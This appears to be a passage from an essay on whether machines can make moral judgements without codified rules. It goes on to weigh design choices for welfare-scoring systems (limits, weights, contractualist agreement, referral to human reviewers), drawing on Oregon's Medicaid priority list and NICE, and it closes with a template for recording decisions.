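Danaher objects that a system can learn from cases without anyone writing down the principles. Delphi learned this way. A defender of the argument could answer that a trained model is still a program, so its moral views are codified in billions of numbers. But this answer changes the meaning of "codifiable". If the word means that people can state the rules, McDowell may well be right that morality isn't codifiable, but a machine doesn't need stated rules. If it means that some finite procedure could make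 moral judgements, a machine does need morality to be codifiable, but McDowell's examples don't show that no such procedure exists. They show only that the rules people can state have exceptions. I can't find a meaning of the word on which both premises are well supported.

Experiments can test whether learned systems handle exceptions well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes MoralExceptQA, a 2022 test of whether models can predict when people would accept breaking a rule. Models predicted people's answers better when the prompt led them through reasoning steps similar to the ones people use. So a partial moral code helped, even though nobody had written a complete one.

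Kilov and colleagues tested an ability closer to the one McDowell and Dancy had in mind, that of noticing what matters in a case. About 590 raters compared answers by six models with answers by members of the public. On published moral dilemmas, the models were at least as good as the public at picking out the morally relevant features. The team then wrote new stories that buried those features among irrelevant details, and three of the six models did significantly worse than the public. The fitted scores imply that raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 53 per cent of the time on the published dilemmas, but only 41 per cent on the new stories. The human answers had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several for each story. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may not have the same weakness. The experiment does not show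 that machines are unable in principle to notice what matters morally.

A system that learns from cases also depends on whose cases they are. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) suggests that a model trained on more varied circumstances than any one person meets could correct a narrow outlook, but might instead adopt the biases of its examples. Critics of Delphi, quoted in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), say that an average of moral judgements often reflects the majority view, which doesn't make it correct.

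A machine without moral judgement might make fewer mistakes than a person who has it. Danaher imagines a soldier who knows when an attack is justified but picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine that picks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. Purves and his co-authors reply that the machine still wouldn't be acting for the right reasons, though they accept that a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh this objection.

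### Four designs and two programmes

A designer has to decide in advance what happens when the welfare score and people's moral judgement disagree. Programme A leaves Ann, Ben and Cy at 4, 5 and 8, and programme B leaves them at 2, 7 and 9. If people think it wrong to leave Ann at 2, the choice between A and B is a case of such disagreement. The last column of the table is for a case in which B instead raises both Ben and Cy to 10.

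| Design | A (total 17) or B (total 18) | A (total 17) or the larger B (total 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Total score only | B | B |
| Limit: leave nobody below 3 if that can be avoided | A | A |
| Weight: gains count double for anyone now below 3 | A, by 4 to 3 | B, by 7 to 4 |
| Agreement: avoid the strongest individual complaint | A, if being badly off strengthens Ann's complaint | Unclear: Ben would lose 5 points under A, and Ann 2 under B |
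| Referral | A person decides | A person decides |

**Limits.** Applying the limit lowers total life satisfaction by one point in the original case and five in the other. It would still apply if the loss were fifty points, because the score can't override it. The limit also treats 2.9 and 3.1 completely differently, although single answers to a life satisfaction question have a random error of about 1.3 points. Someone whose true level is 4 would score below the limit about a fifth of the time.

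People also find ways around a fixed line. Bodenheimer reports that Oregon's doctors occasionally chose a diagnosis above the line for a patient whose illness fell below it. A designer should therefore look for cases clustered just on the favourable side of the line.

A ban on using certain information can also fail if decision-makers bring that information back through their own judgement. After the federal government objected to Oregon's list, the commission used an entirely different method, yet 85 per cent of the items stayed in almost the same place. The survey may never have had much influence, but DiPrete and Coffman say that the commissioners' own judgement brought back many of the public's values. Somebody therefore has to check the results for disabled patients, as well as checking that the banned input has been removed.

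**Weights.** The designer can give Ann's needs extra weight, but a large enough benefit for others can still outweigh them. The designer has to defend the exact number, because any weight below 1.5 would have resulted in B in the original case. Oregon adopted weights in 2006. Its formula multiplied a category weight, such as 40 for treating fatal conditions and 20 for non-fatal ones, by ratings of the condition's impact, the treatment's effectiveness and the need for medical care. An operation for a fatal condition rated 13 for impact, 5 for effectiveness and 1 for need would score 40 × 13 × 5 × 1 = 2,600. Oregon used cost only to break ties, so the list did little to control spending. An actuary estimated that the treatments Oregon funded accounted for about 90 per cent of the cost of the whole list.

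Giving some people's welfare extra weight also takes resources from people whose welfare gets none. In 2009 NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, relaxed its cost limit for life-extending treatments for patients expected to die soon. Suppose such a drug costs £50,000 for each quality-adjusted life year, and the health service could buy one elsewhere for £20,000. For each quality-adjusted life year the drug provides, other patients then lose two and a half. Weights are failing if the designer keeps changing them after seeing the results, because a score adjusted until it always agrees with the designer's judgement can't correct that judgement.

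One way to settle the conflict is to ask which principles people would agree to. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, these are the principles nobody could reasonably reject, and we find them by comparing people's complaints one at a time. The appendicitis patient then comes before the 58 people with sore jaws, because none of the 58 has a complaint as serious as death. But the answer depends on what people know when they agree. If Ann, Ben and Cy had to choose without knowing which of them they would be, and cared only about their expected score, they would pick B, which averages 6, while A averages 5.67.

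Reaching real agreement takes a long time, and the people who take part may not represent those affected. At Oregon's community forums, two thirds of those attending worked in health care and only 5 per cent were on Medicaid, although organisations representing Medicaid patients were active in the process. A designer could have a language model predict what people would accept, but predicting that Ann would consent doesn't mean she has consented. If the people burdened by a rule keep objecting to it and had no part in choosing it, the agreement probably didn't include them.

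A system can refer a case to a person whenever the score breaks a limit or two standards disagree. This suits unfamiliar cases, which a rule written in advance is most likely to get wrong. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a year and refers 3 per cent of them, reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. Reviewers may also bring back the partiality that the score was meant to remove. Bodenheimer describes a health plan's committee that approved a $75,000 treatment for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, although the treatment was unproven and fell below Oregon's cut-off for coverage. The decision may have been right, but without a record of the reasons, nobody can tell whether the committee would have done the same for a 50-year-old man.

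The opposite failure is a reviewer who approves whatever the system suggests. The designer can test for this by planting 50 cases with obvious errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. The designer can also test consistency by sending the same case to two reviewers separately.

A sensible design for the two programmes would combine these. The system could apply the limit when doing so lowers the welfare score only slightly, as it does here, and refer the case when the score would fall by more than, say, three points. The people affected should help choose both numbers before anyone knows which programme would be selected as a result.

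### A record of the decision

Whichever design is used, someone should be able to find out later which standard decided a case. The entries below are for a choice of A under the limit.

1. **Options and scores.** A has a total of 17 and B has 18, on a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10.
2. **Possible error.** The totals differ by one point, which is less than the usual random error in one person's answer.
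3. **The conflicting judgement, and who made it.** The people consulted thought it wrong to leave Ann at 2. They had seen all six scores.
4. **Diagnosis.** The team rechecked the data and found no mistake. The total gives no priority to people who are badly off, so the measure omits something these people value.
5. **The standard that decided.** "Leave nobody below 3 if that can be avoided." The designers adopted it before they knew the options.
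6. **The cost, and who bears it.** The decision gives up one point in total. Ben goes without two points and Cy without one, so that Ann can have two.
7. **What would have changed the decision.** Good evidence that Ann would reach 3 under B, or a loss of more than three points from choosing A, which would have sent the case to a reviewer.
8. **Appeal and review.** Name the person who can overturn the decision, and set a date for asking Ann, Ben and Cy how they are doing.
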